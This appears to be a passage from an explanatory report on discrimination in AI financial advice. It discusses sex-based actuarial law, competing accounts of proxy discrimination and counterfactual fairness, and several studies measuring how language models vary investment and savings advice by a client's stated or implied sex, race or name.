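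If an insurer may not charge Laura more because women live longer, it might seem that an advisor may not tell her to spend less for the same reason. The argument in *Manhart* fits her case closely, because if she follows the longer plan and dies at 75, she will have spent about $2,100 a year less in retirement than a man with the same savings, and nobody will compensate her. Kokott's complaint also applies, since the advisor used her sex when it could have asked about her health.

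The opposite answer is that an advisor may consider a client's sex, because advice differs from insurance pricing. When a ban on pricing by sex makes an insurer charge men and women the same, everyone in the pool shares the cost of long lives. A retiree living off her own savings has no pool, so if her advisor ignores the chance that she will live to 93 and she does, she bears the whole shortfall. She can also reject her advisor's plan, but she can't get an insurance policy without accepting the insurer's price.

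The law mostly supports this second answer. *Manhart* covered only employers' pension plans. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) say insurers may still use sex to calculate their reserves and to interpret medical facts such as a family history of breast cancer, as long as two people don't pay different premiums simply because of their sex. The guidelines also note that a separate directive lets employers' pension schemes pay men and women different benefits when actuarial data justify it. EU law is stricter about private annuities than about employers' pensions, while US law is the reverse. Neither rests on a general principle that would settle the question for advice. Still, the 2004 directive's ordinary ban on treating women less favourably in services could apply to a plan that gave a woman less to spend only because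 of her sex.

Ethically, the second answer shows only that an advisor must allow for long lives, not that it should do so only, or mainly, for women. A quarter of 65-year-old men also reach 90, and a plan that ends at that age would leave them with only their pensions. Planning to the same late age for everyone, adjusted for what each client says about health and spending, protects both sexes. An advisor that can do this has little reason to set the planning age by sex.

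### Disclosed and inferred traits

One advisor may offer sharia-compliant funds to a client who asks for them, and another may offer the same funds to Sam Khan without being asked. The first advisor knows that the client is Muslim and wants her faith to affect the advice, because she has said so. Sam's advisor has guessed both from his surname. Sam may not be Muslim, and if he is, he may still be happy with ordinary bonds.

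An advisor shouldn't use a trait in every way it can just because the client disclosed it. If a client says she is a US citizen, the advisor can apply a tax rule that covers every US citizen. If she says she is a woman, the advisor learns only that she belongs to a group that lives longer on average. It may tell her how many women reach 90, particularly if she asks, but it shouldn't change the length of her plan without telling her. Information can also steer clients if only some of them receive it. An advisor that warned only women about outliving their savings would probably make its female clients more cautious.

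The advisor needs more certainty to narrow a client's options than to add to them, as with Sam's list of funds. Mentioning ABLE accounts to a disabled client who isn't eligible wastes a minute of her time, but removing growth funds from her list because she is disabled could lose her thousands of dollars.

The hardest cases arise when the advisor has good evidence of a trait the client hasn't mentioned, and ignoring it could cost the client a lot of money. Suppose a client links her bank account and asks for help building an emergency fund, and her records show a monthly SSI payment. If the advisor ignores the payment to protect her privacy or treat her like other clients, she could lose almost $12,000 a year in benefits. But the payment could also belong to a child whose money she manages, in which case SSI's $2,000 asset limit might not apply to her own savings in the same way. Before recommending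 an amount, the advisor should ask whether anyone in her household receives benefits that depend on savings. It could ask every client who wants an emergency fund the same question, including those who haven't linked an account.

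## How neutral facts come to stand in for protected traits

Suppose a firm deletes sex from every client record so that its advisor can never use it. The advisor still has two years of each client's card payments, and several purchases together can be strong evidence of sex even when each one alone is weak. For example, say half the clients are women, and five kinds of purchase are each twice as common among women as among men. If those purchases are independent of one another within each sex, a client who makes all five has about a 97% probability of being a woman.

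### Why deleting the trait isn't enough

A system that learns to predict something will use facts that stand in for a protected trait whenever they improve the prediction. *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance* (Morse and Pence, 2020) describes an Amazon tool for reviewing job applications that marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". The tool had learned from the résumés of past applicants, most of them men. Amazon scrapped it in 2017.

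Banning the most obvious stand-ins doesn't help much. Hellman explains that if a bank stops its system from using postcodes, the system will find other facts that correlate with race slightly less well, and if the bank bans those, the system will find others. This requires no intent to discriminate, because the system uses whatever predicts its target, such as loan repayment.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) explains when neutral facts are most likely to stand in for a protected trait. It calls a trait "directly predictive" if it helps to predict an outcome in a way that no other available data can. Sex is probably directly predictive of lifespan, even after an advisor has asked about health. A model trained to forecast how long clients live would therefore be more accurate if it reconstructed their sex from their purchases.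 The risk is much lower when a trait is useful only because it stands for something that could be measured instead. If the women in a firm's records have smaller pensions, a model that is given each client's pension does not have to estimate it from the client's sex.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes separate legal tests for whether a system could use a fact as a stand-in for a protected trait (proxy capacity) and whether it actually does (proxy use). Bank records give almost any advisor the capacity to infer a client's sex or religion, so capacity alone can't show that the advisor has done anything wrong.

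### What makes a fact a proxy

Nearly every fact about a client correlates with some protected trait. Salary correlates with sex, for example, and savings with race. If correlation alone made a fact a proxy, an advisor that had to avoid proxies could use almost no facts about its clients. Lawyers and philosophers have therefore proposed several narrower definitions, which conflict with one another.

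Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination statistically. A neutral practice qualifies if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker "at least in part" because it does so. They imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. If the insurer already knew each applicant's genes, knowing about membership would probably not improve its predictions, so membership is a proxy for genes.

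By the same test, membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well among applicants of the same race, even if most members are Black. Black applicants still pay more, which Prince and Schwarcz regard as an ordinary disparate impact.

Hellman objects that the test misses a case many people would call a proxy. A bank's software has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, and so disproportionately turns away Black and Latino borrowers. This resembles redlining, in which US lenders deliberately refused to serve Black neighbourhoods, but here nobody intends it. Postcodes would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race, because they also correlate with wealth and income, so Hellman concludes that the test doesn't count them as a proxy for race. But she takes Prince and Schwarcz to require that a proxy's usefulness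 come only from its link to the trait. Their wording is "at least in part", so postcodes could still qualify if race explained some of their predictive power.

In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues instead that a fact is a proxy when it picks out members of a group because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against that group. Postcodes qualify because past discrimination helped determine who lives where. On her account, the fact need not correlate with the trait today. Hellman replies that the account probably fails for the Facebook group. She uses a simpler version of the case, a support group for people with a genetic disease, and points out that patients would seek one another's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

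US constitutional law focuses on intent. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on an exam for a job with the Massachusetts Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, because its law put veterans first. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. Legislators knew it would hurt women, but the Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" such an effect, not merely "in spite of" it.

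On this view, neither the Facebook group nor the bank's postcodes are proxies, and machine learning will hardly ever produce one unless somebody programs it to. Section 1981 has the same weakness because it requires intent. Other legal systems don't emphasize intent as American law does. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) explains that direct discrimination in the UK requires only that someone would have been treated better but for the protected trait.

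Hellman proposes that we stop asking which definition is correct. All of them describe ways people use the word, and she sees no neutral standard for choosing among them. She thinks people usually care about the practical question of whether a decision based on the neutral fact should require the same justification as one based on the trait. The answer is easy in some cases. For example, Morse and Pence note that US law generally treats an employer who rejects people with grey hair as discriminating directly by age.

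Hellman says that in harder cases the answer depends on two further disputes, one of which is about what discrimination is. Suppose a manager named Jack sincerely rejects racism but unconsciously rates Jamal's application lower because Jamal is Black. Jack has discriminated if discrimination means that race caused the decision, but not if it means treating race as a reason. People who think discrimination means treating race as a reason will accept only intentional proxies, while the causal view leaves room for all three accounts.

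The other dispute is about why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman believes it does so because distinctions based on them are especially likely to demean people. She therefore asks whether using the neutral fact would convey a similar message to using the trait itself. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, conveys much the same message as marking down women, so she counts it as a proxy. Lending by postcode is a closer case, but she finds it plausible that this is a proxy for race because so many people know the history of redlining. In her view, a university that prefers applicants whose parents have no degree is not using a proxy for race, even if it adopted the preference to admit more Black students.

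Defining a proxy by what a practice conveys makes the label less predictable than a statistical test would, since people disagree about what practices convey. The advantage for an advisor is that calling something a proxy doesn't settle whether using it is wrong. For example, a weekly donation to a mosque strongly suggests a client's religion, so the advisor should treat the donation as it would treat religion itself. Religion can properly affect the advice if the client wants it to.

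### One postcode rule in two worlds

A firm has 1,000 clients, half from group A and half from group B. Postcode X has 400 clients from group A and 100 from group B, and postcode Y has 100 from group A and 400 from group B. The advisor is meant to tell clients who have emergency savings to invest, and the others to build up cash first, but it has no data on who has savings. The table shows the percentage of clients who have savings in two possible scenarios.

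| | A in X | B in X | A in Y | B in Y | All of X | All of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World one | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 54% | 36% |
| World two | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

In world one, savings depend on a client's group, not on where she lives. Postcode X does better only because more of group A live there. In world two, savings depend on postcode, not group, and group A does better overall, by 54% to 36%, only because more of its members live in X.

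Suppose the advisor gives everyone in a postcode the advice that suits most clients there, so it tells everyone in X to invest and everyone in Y to save. In both worlds, it tells 80% of group A and 20% of group B to invest. The advice is wrong for 410 clients in world one and 350 in world two.

On the statistical account, postcodes are a proxy in world one but not in world two. In world one, they predict nothing among clients of the same group, so they are useful only because of their link to the group. In world two, they predict savings equally well within each group.

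On Johnson's account, whether postcode X is a proxy depends on why the groups live apart, not on these percentages. It is a proxy in both worlds if landlords once kept group B out, but it may be a proxy in neither if the reason is innocent, such as recent migrants settling near relatives. On the intentional account, the answer depends on whether the firm chose postcodes in order to sort clients by group, which the table doesn't show either. Hellman would ask what sorting people by neighbourhood conveys in that country, and her answer could also be the same for both worlds.

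A firm also can't run the statistical test unless it records its clients' groups. Without those records, it would see only that savings are more common in X than in Y, which is true in both worlds, so it couldn't tell whether its rule was a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz therefore suggest allowing or even requiring firms to collect data on protected traits.

But the advisor can ask its clients whether they have emergency savings. If they answer accurately, it avoids the 410 or 350 mistakes. Postcode and group then add no useful information in either world, so the advisor doesn't need to know which world it is in or which philosopher is right.

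Asking still produces unequal results, though the gaps are smaller than the one the postcode rule produced. In world one, the advisor would now tell 60% of group A and 30% of group B to invest. In world two, it would tell 54% and 36%. On Johnson's account, savings may themselves be a proxy if past discrimination explains why group B has less. That could be a good reason for a lender to reconsider how it uses savings, but an advisor still needs to know which clients lack a reserve.

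An advisor can't always avoid proxies by asking clients directly, because some clients won't answer and others don't know. No client can say when she will die, for example, so an advisor that plans for long lives still faces the problem of proxies.

### Fairness in terms of cause and effect

Computer scientists have tried to make the idea of "because of race" exact by describing what causes what. The best-known definition comes from Matt Kusner and colleagues in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision about someone is fair, on this definition, if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. In symbols:

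P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the client's protected trait, X is everything else the system knows about her, and Ŷ is the system's decision. Ŷ(a′) is the decision she would have received if her trait had been a′ instead of a. The two sides of the equation must be equal for every possible decision y and every alternative a′.

To check this, an analyst first uses the client's record to estimate background facts about her that her group didn't affect, such as luck or talent. The analyst then changes her group, recalculates everything the group affects, and runs the system again. Changing only the entry for her group is not enough, because her education, salary and savings might also have been different if she had belonged to another group.

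This is why the definition fits advice badly. Take a member of group B in world one who has no savings. Suppose that group membership causes the difference in savings, and that anyone who would have savings as a member of B would also have them as a member of A. Then there is about a 43% chance that she would have had savings as a member of A. An advisor that asked about her savings and told her to build some would violate counterfactual fairness, because it might have told her to invest if she had belonged to A. But she has no savings, and buying stocks won't pay for her next car repair. *Counterfactual Fairness* aims to compensate people for social biases, which may suit university admissions, but an advisor can't compensate a client by pretending that she has money.

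Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer a way around this in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). They draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. People can label a fact in the graph a "resolving variable" if they accept the protected trait's influence on it as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if a path of arrows leads from the trait to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

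In one example, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and once researchers adjusted for department, women did slightly better than men. If department choice is a resolving variable, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination. Someone who thinks schools steered women away from the less competitive departments might refuse to call department choice a resolving variable.

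A proxy, in this framework, is an effect of the trait that people decide should not influence the outcome. The postcode example gives four graphs:

- World one, using postcodes: group → postcode → advice, and separately group → savings
- World one, after asking: group → savings → advice
- World two, using postcodes: group → postcode → advice, and also postcode → savings
- World two, after asking: group → postcode → savings → advice

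If savings are a resolving variable, meaning that a client's group may acceptably influence advice through them, and postcodes are a proxy, the postcode rule fails in both cases. Once the advisor asks clients about their savings, group membership affects the advice only through savings, so no unresolved discrimination remains.

World two still has a complication, because a path also runs through the postcode. Kilbertus and colleagues say a system is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of its decisions. In world two, moving people from Y to X would raise their chance of having savings from 30% to 60%, and so change their advice. One of the researchers' remedies is to subtract the proxy's effect. If living in X added $5,000 to a typical client's savings, the advisor would treat a client there with $8,000 as though she had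 $3,000, and give her the wrong plan.

A variant called individual proxy discrimination suits advice better. It tests whether changing only the proxy would change the decision for people who are alike in every other fact the system uses. An advisor that has asked about savings passes, because it gives two clients with the same savings the same advice even if their postcodes differ.

Data alone isn't enough to draw the causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal histories can generate identical statistics even though only one contains unresolved discrimination. No test based only on the statistics can always tell them apart, so someone has to defend a view of what caused what.

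A more basic objection is that nobody can switch a person's race or sex and leave everything else as it was. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that the definition has no definite meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider. If Laura had been born a boy, she might have studied something else, entered another trade and made different friends. It isn't obvious how much of this belongs in the comparison. Lily Hu, whose work Hellman discusses, goes further, arguing that some of the social facts that correlate with being Black are part of what it is to be Black. If she is right, it is barely coherent to imagine changing a Black client's race while keeping all those facts the same.

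Because no experimenter can change a client's race, Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on proxies for it instead. An experimenter can, for example, change the name at the bottom of a client's message. This shows how a system reacts to the name, which tells us less than the effect of race would but is much easier to measure. The advisor can react to a client's race only through information that reaches it in some form.

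### What a conversation gives away

A client who types to a language model sends many such signals without meaning to. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested how models respond to these signals. They used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various language models, which also records each person's sex, ethnicity, age and religion. The researchers placed each conversation before a new question, such as whether a symptom called for a doctor, as if the same user were asking it. They chose questions whose correct answers shouldn't depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked the medical ones.

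The test covered two openly available models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. In some subject areas, the answers for Black and white users differed significantly on more than half the questions, as did those for women and men. The models recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users than to equally qualified white users, and higher salaries to women than to men. They were also more likely to tell Black users to seek medical help.

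A change on half the questions doesn't mean that half the users got a different answer, because a statistical test on thousands of conversations can detect tiny differences. The medical and legal questions were also chosen because each model was least sure about them, which makes their answers the easiest to change. People in different groups may have talked about different subjects, not just in different styles. Both models are also far behind today's best. But none of this is a reason for a salary recommendation to depend on an earlier, unrelated chat.

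A model's answers can depend on how it learns a user's identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared names, explicit statements and conversation histories as signals of the same identity. Names and histories written by a language model moved answers furthest from those given with no signal, probably because such contexts were unusual for the models. But explicit statements were the main source of differences between groups. If adding any name lowers the recommended equity share from 75% to 70% for Daniel and Laura alike, the model is sensitive to names but isn't discriminating between the two clients. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also found that conclusions vary with the cue used, so an experiment with names alone can't establish how a model treats a group in general.

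*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also looked for these effects inside language models, using cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" and a question about playground games. The researchers compared a model's internal activity with and without each cue, and found that in certain layers the difference tracked how far its recommendations shifted. When a message contained several cues, they could reconstruct the combined signal from the separate ones. Small hints therefore seem to add up inside a language model, much as purchases do in a conventional prediction system.

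A model may react to such hints without ever classifying the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* found little sign that models connect a name or a chat history with their internal representation of an explicit description such as "I am a woman". Even if a firm tests its model and finds that it guesses clients' sex badly, the model could therefore still give men and women different advice.

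*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found a similar gap in models that listen to speech, where a voice can suggest the speaker's sex and age. The models often failed to adapt their answers when asked to, whether or not they were good at identifying speakers' traits. Models that adapted more also tended to stereotype more when the speaker's sex was irrelevant to the question. Telling a model the speaker's sex increased both adaptation and stereotyping. An advisor therefore has to know when a trait is relevant, in addition to recognizing it.

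Memory can carry these effects from one conversation into another. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, explains that a model may store a fact at the user's request, or without being asked if the fact could be useful later. Suppose a client asks in March about maternity pay, and the model stores the fact that she is expecting a baby. In November, she asks how much of her pension to hold in stocks. If the stored fact leads the model to assume that she will stop working, it may recommend a lower share, and she will not know why.

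### Filling in what the client leaves out

In that example, the model changes its advice by guessing a fact the client never gave. Most requests for advice leave out something important, such as how the client feels about losses or how long she expects to work. To recommend a specific number, the model has to assume something about these facts, even if it never says so.

A stereotype can enter the advice when an advisor guesses at something the client hasn't said. Suppose an advisor would recommend 80% in stocks to clients who are comfortable with risk and 60% to cautious ones. If a client doesn't mention risk, the advisor averages the two figures, weighted by how likely each attitude seems. If it assumes that 75% of men and 50% of women are comfortable with risk, it will recommend 75% in stocks to Daniel and 70% to Laura. A language model doesn't necessarily do this arithmetic, but its answers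 can come out as though it did.

This is a form of statistical discrimination. Morse and Pence describe lenders doing the same when they can't observe an applicant's credit risk, but a lender has a financial incentive to get the group average right. A language model learns from text, in which stereotypes may be stronger than the real differences. If 60% of men and 55% of women were in fact comfortable with risk, the same calculation would give 72% and 71%, a gap of one point instead of five. Morse and Pence cite a 2017 study by Caliskan and colleagues, which found that software trained on internet text associated male names with careers and female names with families. An advisor with similar associations might assume that a woman will take years off work when she has said nothing about it.

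Telling a model more about a client doesn't always prevent this. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave seven models demographic profiles of users and measured how well their answers matched those users' values. For five of the models, accuracy rose on average, but only because the answers for people with similar profiles became more alike. Answers improved for people who were typical of their group, but could stop reflecting the ways an unusual member differed from it.

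Real conversation history partly offset this effect, and it helped most where the stereotyping was worst. But when researchers added supposed memories based on survey data about people's values in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.1, the measured similarity of the answers rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Stored memories may therefore help only if they record something specific to the person. For example, an advisor learns more about Laura from "kept all her stocks through the last crash" than from "40-year-old woman, moderately cautious", which mostly encourages it to fall back on an average.

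A firm can test whether a gap comes from this kind of guessing by supplying the missing fact. Suppose the advisor recommends 75% to Daniel and 70% to Laura when neither mentions risk. The firm then adds the same sentence to both requests, saying that the client could watch the account lose a third of its value without selling. If both now get 80%, the advisor had been guessing Laura's risk tolerance from her sex, and it can avoid the mistake by asking. If Laura still gets less, and no other relevant fact is missing from the requests, more questions won't help, and the firm will have to change the model or its instructions.

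## How current AI models treat different clients

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested models on clients who differed in sex, race, caste or age. Some studies gave the models a full profile of each client, which left them little to guess, while others gave them little more than a request for advice.

### A thousand full profiles

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (Agliata and Hasso, 2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, uses the fullest client profiles. The researchers created 1,000 fictional clients and sent each profile five times to each of three models, GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, for a total of 15,000 recommendations. Every client had $200,000 to invest. Each profile gave the client's age, income, type of job, family situation, risk tolerance, goal and time horizon, along with a name that implied sex and ethnicity, such as Sarah Anderson or Jamal Washington.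 The model had to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks, and the researchers instructed it not to refuse or suggest asking someone else.

Agliata and Hasso combined these facts at random so they could estimate the effect of each one separately. Risk tolerance and time horizon mattered by far the most. One statistic measures how much worse predictions of a model's choices become when a given fact is left out. For Claude, it was about 5,000 for risk tolerance and 15 for sex, and for GPT, it was about 7,100 for risk tolerance and 0.5 for sex.

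The table shows the estimated chance that each model recommends the riskiest portfolio. The first row describes a single white man of 45 with no dependents, moderate risk tolerance and a salary of $300,000, who is investing for retirement over 30 years. Each later row changes one fact about him.

| Client | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man of 45 | 3.9% | 36.5% | 17.1% |
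| Aged 28 | 8.6% | 55.3% | 26.3% |
| Aged 62 | 1.9% | 34.5% | 5.3% |
| Married with dependents | 1.6% | 19.7% | 9.9% |
| A woman | 4.3% | 41.9% | 22.9% |
| Black | 3.6% | 28.5% | 18.4% |
| Hispanic | 2.9% | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| Asian | 3.2% | 27.8% | 17.2% |

Agliata and Hasso chose a client close to the border between two portfolios because a small influence has the largest visible effect there. For most of the 1,000 clients, changing the name would rarely change the recommendation.

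All three models recommended fewer stocks to older clients, even when the time horizon was the same. The 62-year-old in the table is like Ruth investing for her grandchildren, because the money will stay invested for decades. Some extra caution may still be right, because the profile doesn't say when the client will stop working, and a 62-year-old usually has less left to earn than a 45-year-old. But Gemini and Claude add that caution at different ages, so they can't both be right about these clients. Gemini's advice becomes much more cautious between 28 and 45 and hardly changes after that, while Claude's changes most between 45 and 62.

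The models also recommended fewer stocks to married and divorced clients than to single ones. In this experiment, every married or divorced client had dependents and no single client did, so the effect may come entirely from the dependents. Having dependents would be a reasonable ground for different advice, because supporting a child is a financial commitment.

Sex should have made no difference to the advice, because the profile already gave the client's risk tolerance. Agliata and Hasso detected no effect of sex for GPT or Gemini, but Claude's odds of choosing a riskier portfolio were 1.44 times as high for a woman as for an otherwise identical man. They detected this difference only after enlarging their sample. If Claude always recommends either 60% or 90% in stocks to the clients in the table, the woman's average share in stocks is about 1.7 percentage points higher than the man's.

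Claude treated men and women differently for no financial reason, and the difference went against the usual stereotype. The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have done less than its competitors to make its model ignore sex. That wouldn't explain why the difference went against the stereotype, since a model that absorbed stereotypes from its training text should give women fewer stocks. Training against the stereotype may have overcorrected, but the experiment can't show this.

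Gemini recommended slightly safer portfolios to clients with Black, Hispanic or Asian names. In the table, their chance of getting the riskiest portfolio is 8 to 10 percentage points lower than the white client's, which would cut their average equity share by 2 to 3 points. The evidence is weaker than for Claude's sex effect. The effect was only just statistically significant, and the researchers couldn't establish that Gemini differed from the other two models in this respect. When they ran Gemini again with its randomness turned down, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer significant in the smaller sample.

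The choice of model affected the advice much more than the client's name did. GPT, Gemini and Claude all recommended the same portfolio for only 73% of the profiles. GPT and Gemini agreed on 94%, but Claude recommended a riskier portfolio than GPT for 253 of the 1,000 clients and a safer one for 3. Claude recommended the safest portfolio 28% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT and 47% for Gemini. It also recommended more risk for a child's education savings than for retirement savings, even over the same number of years, while the other two recommended less. Switching from GPT to Claude changed the equity share by 30 points for about a quarter of the clients. This doesn't treat anyone worse because of a protected trait, but it means at least one of the models is giving many people an unsuitable portfolio.

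The experiment has some limits. Real clients rarely state their risk tolerance in one word, and Agliata and Hasso warn that names may matter more when the financial facts are vague. Having only three portfolios to choose from can hide small differences in advice, and a name is a weaker signal of sex or race than an explicit statement. Combining client details at random can also produce implausible clients, such as a 62-year-old saving for a house deposit she won't need for 30 years.

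### One changed word

Two earlier studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about the effect of a client's sex. In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) gave 33 widely used models from five companies pairs of requests that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models recommended that women put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds. The gap appeared across companies, in older and newer models, and in simple and complex ones. It shrank when the researchers gave the models more information about the investor, but it didn't disappear.

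Suppose bonds return 2% a year and stocks return 6%, and a man and a woman each invest $10,000 for 40 years. He holds 70% in stocks and she holds 68.2%, a gap of 1.8 points, so his portfolio earns 4.8% a year and hers about 4.73%. He ends up with about $65,200 and she with about $63,500, nearly 3% less. If they invested the same amount every year instead of a lump sum, she would end up with 1.7% less, because most of the money would have less time to grow.

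Her portfolio also fluctuates less, so the real loss depends on how close 70% is to the share that Merton's formula gives her. If the formula gives 70%, then 68.2% is almost as good, because extra return and extra risk nearly balance there. If it gives far more than 70%, as it does for Laura, the model has lowered a share that was already too low, and the lower risk makes up for much less of the lost money.

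Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, found no evidence of discrimination by sex. They asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles, which differed in risk preferences, home country, interest in sustainable investing, sex and investment experience. The models generally took the important characteristics into account, and larger models adapted more to the investor than smaller ones did. The recommended portfolios had performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones.

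Differences in the information given to the models could explain much of the disagreement. Fieberg and colleagues' profiles included the investor's risk preferences and experience, two facts a model might otherwise guess from sex. Foltyn and Olsson found a smaller gap when they supplied more information, and Agliata and Hasso found no detectable sex effect in two of their three models when they gave full profiles.

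A small gap is also easy to miss because a model's advice varies even when the request is the same. Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same requests to GPT-5.2 five times each, and the recommended equity share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. With that much variation, a gap of 1.8 points, or whatever remains of it after the model learns the client's risk preferences, can be hard to detect. Averaging over many models can also hide opposite effects. If one model recommends 2 points more equity for women than for men and another recommends 2 points less, the average gap is zero even though both models discriminate.

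The models' different ages are a less likely explanation, since Foltyn and Olsson found the gap in several generations of models. More likely, many models recommend slightly safer portfolios for women when they have little information about the client, and this gap shrinks when they have more.

### Requests in people's own words

Researchers wrote the requests in all three of these studies, so men and women asked for advice in the same words, though real men and women may word their requests differently. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore had members of the public write the prompts. They used prompts from 952 people, after removing responses that were too vague or that an AI seemed to have written.

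Their prompts were short. A typical respondent described her finances in 43 words, then asked about spending and investing in 27 words each. Only 34% of the descriptions included a dollar amount, and only about 40% of the investment requests mentioned risk. A model answering such a request has to assume far more about the client than the models in the Bond experiment did.

To find out where the advice would lead, the researchers simulated 1,000 people who follow it from age 22. Each year of the simulation has four steps:

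1. The program picks a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces any ages and amounts in that respondent's prompts with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answers the prompts in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model converts the answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and put into each type of investment.
4. The program draws the year's events, such as a pay rise, a lost job or a market crash, and updates the person's savings.

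In one example, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2's advice includes keeping three to six months of expenses in cash and automatically investing 15% to 25% of his pay. The smaller model converts this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 more in safe assets and $12,445 more in stock funds. The next year, his pay has changed and the program draws a new prompt.

The researchers then ran the simulation once using only prompts by men and once using only prompts by women, keeping jobs, pay and market returns the same. The people who followed the advice given to women had $60,000 (4.1%) less at age 60. They had saved almost the same amount but had held, on average, 2.9 percentage points less of their portfolios in equities.

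Other differences between clients mattered about as much. Prompts from people who got at least one of five basic finance questions wrong led to $46,000 less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people who got all five right, again mostly because of a lower equity share. Prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to $100,000 less, because the model told them to save less. Neither financial literacy nor experience with AI is a protected trait, but clients who know little about finance probably need good advice more than those who know a lot.

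### What clients write and what the model adds

A lower equity share for women could result from what women write or from how the model responds to a woman. Choukhmane and colleagues separated the two by taking the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's sex and adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random, so either label could appear on a prompt written by a man or a woman.

When prompts carried the same gender label, the model's recommended share in diversified stock funds was 0.96 points lower for prompts written by women than for those written by men. On the same kinds of prompts, the label "woman" lowered the share by 0.54 points compared with the label "man". A woman's prompt labelled as a woman's therefore got a share 1.50 points lower than a man's prompt labelled as a man's. About two-thirds of that gap came from what people wrote and one-third from how the model responded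 to the label.

The pattern was different for risky investments such as individual stocks, crypto and gold. The model recommended putting slightly less into them in response to women's prompts, but the label made no difference. The researchers also found no clear effect on how much the model told people to save.

The difference in the model's advice is disparate treatment, because the clients differed only in their stated sex. The researchers note that the model may be using sex as a signal of risk preferences or job security, or repeating stereotypes from its training data.

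The other two-thirds is harder to judge. Men more often wrote about stocks and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt, credit unions and certificates of deposit (savings accounts that pay a fixed rate for a fixed period). Some of this should affect the advice. A client who owes $8,000 on a credit card at 22% interest should usually pay that off before she buys stocks. But a client may ask about certificates of deposit only because her mother used them, and a model that takes the question as a sign of caution will give her a safer portfolio than she would choose if she knew the alternatives. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from relevant facts like the debt and how much from misreadings like this one. Even when an advisor correctly understands that a client prefers caution, it still has to decide whether to accept that preference.

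The split applies to a single year's advice, so it doesn't show that the model's reaction to a client's sex accounts for a third of the $60,000 gap. The labels are also more explicit than the hints in most real conversations, such as a mention of a husband, and the model may respond to hints differently.

### Race and caste

Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the experiment with race, adding "I am Black", "I am Asian" or "I am White" to the prompts. The labels had almost no effect. Compared with "I am White", "I am Black" changed the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.03 points. The margin of error was about 0.35 points, small enough to rule out an effect as large as the one for sex. "I am Asian" lowered the share by an estimated 0.16 points, which could easily be chance.

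What people wrote affected the advice. Prompts by Black respondents led the model to recommend 0.66 points more in stock funds than prompts by white respondents with the same label, and prompts by Asian respondents led it to recommend 0.65 points less. An auditor who compared only the average advice for each group might have blamed the model for gaps that came from the prompts.

The researchers suggest that developers may train their models more strictly to ignore race than to ignore sex. They also caution that such training would target statements like "I am Black", so the model might still react to a name or a dialect. Agliata and Hasso used names, and their results for Gemini fit this caution, but those results come from a different model and are only weakly significant.

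*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a smaller test that found larger differences. Researchers at the University of Georgia gave the same three questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, changing only the person's race or sex. The first question was about emergency savings for a 30-year-old who earns $100,000 and supports a spouse and two children. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger reserves for women and African Americans. Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone, about $10,000 more than the average for the other chatbots.

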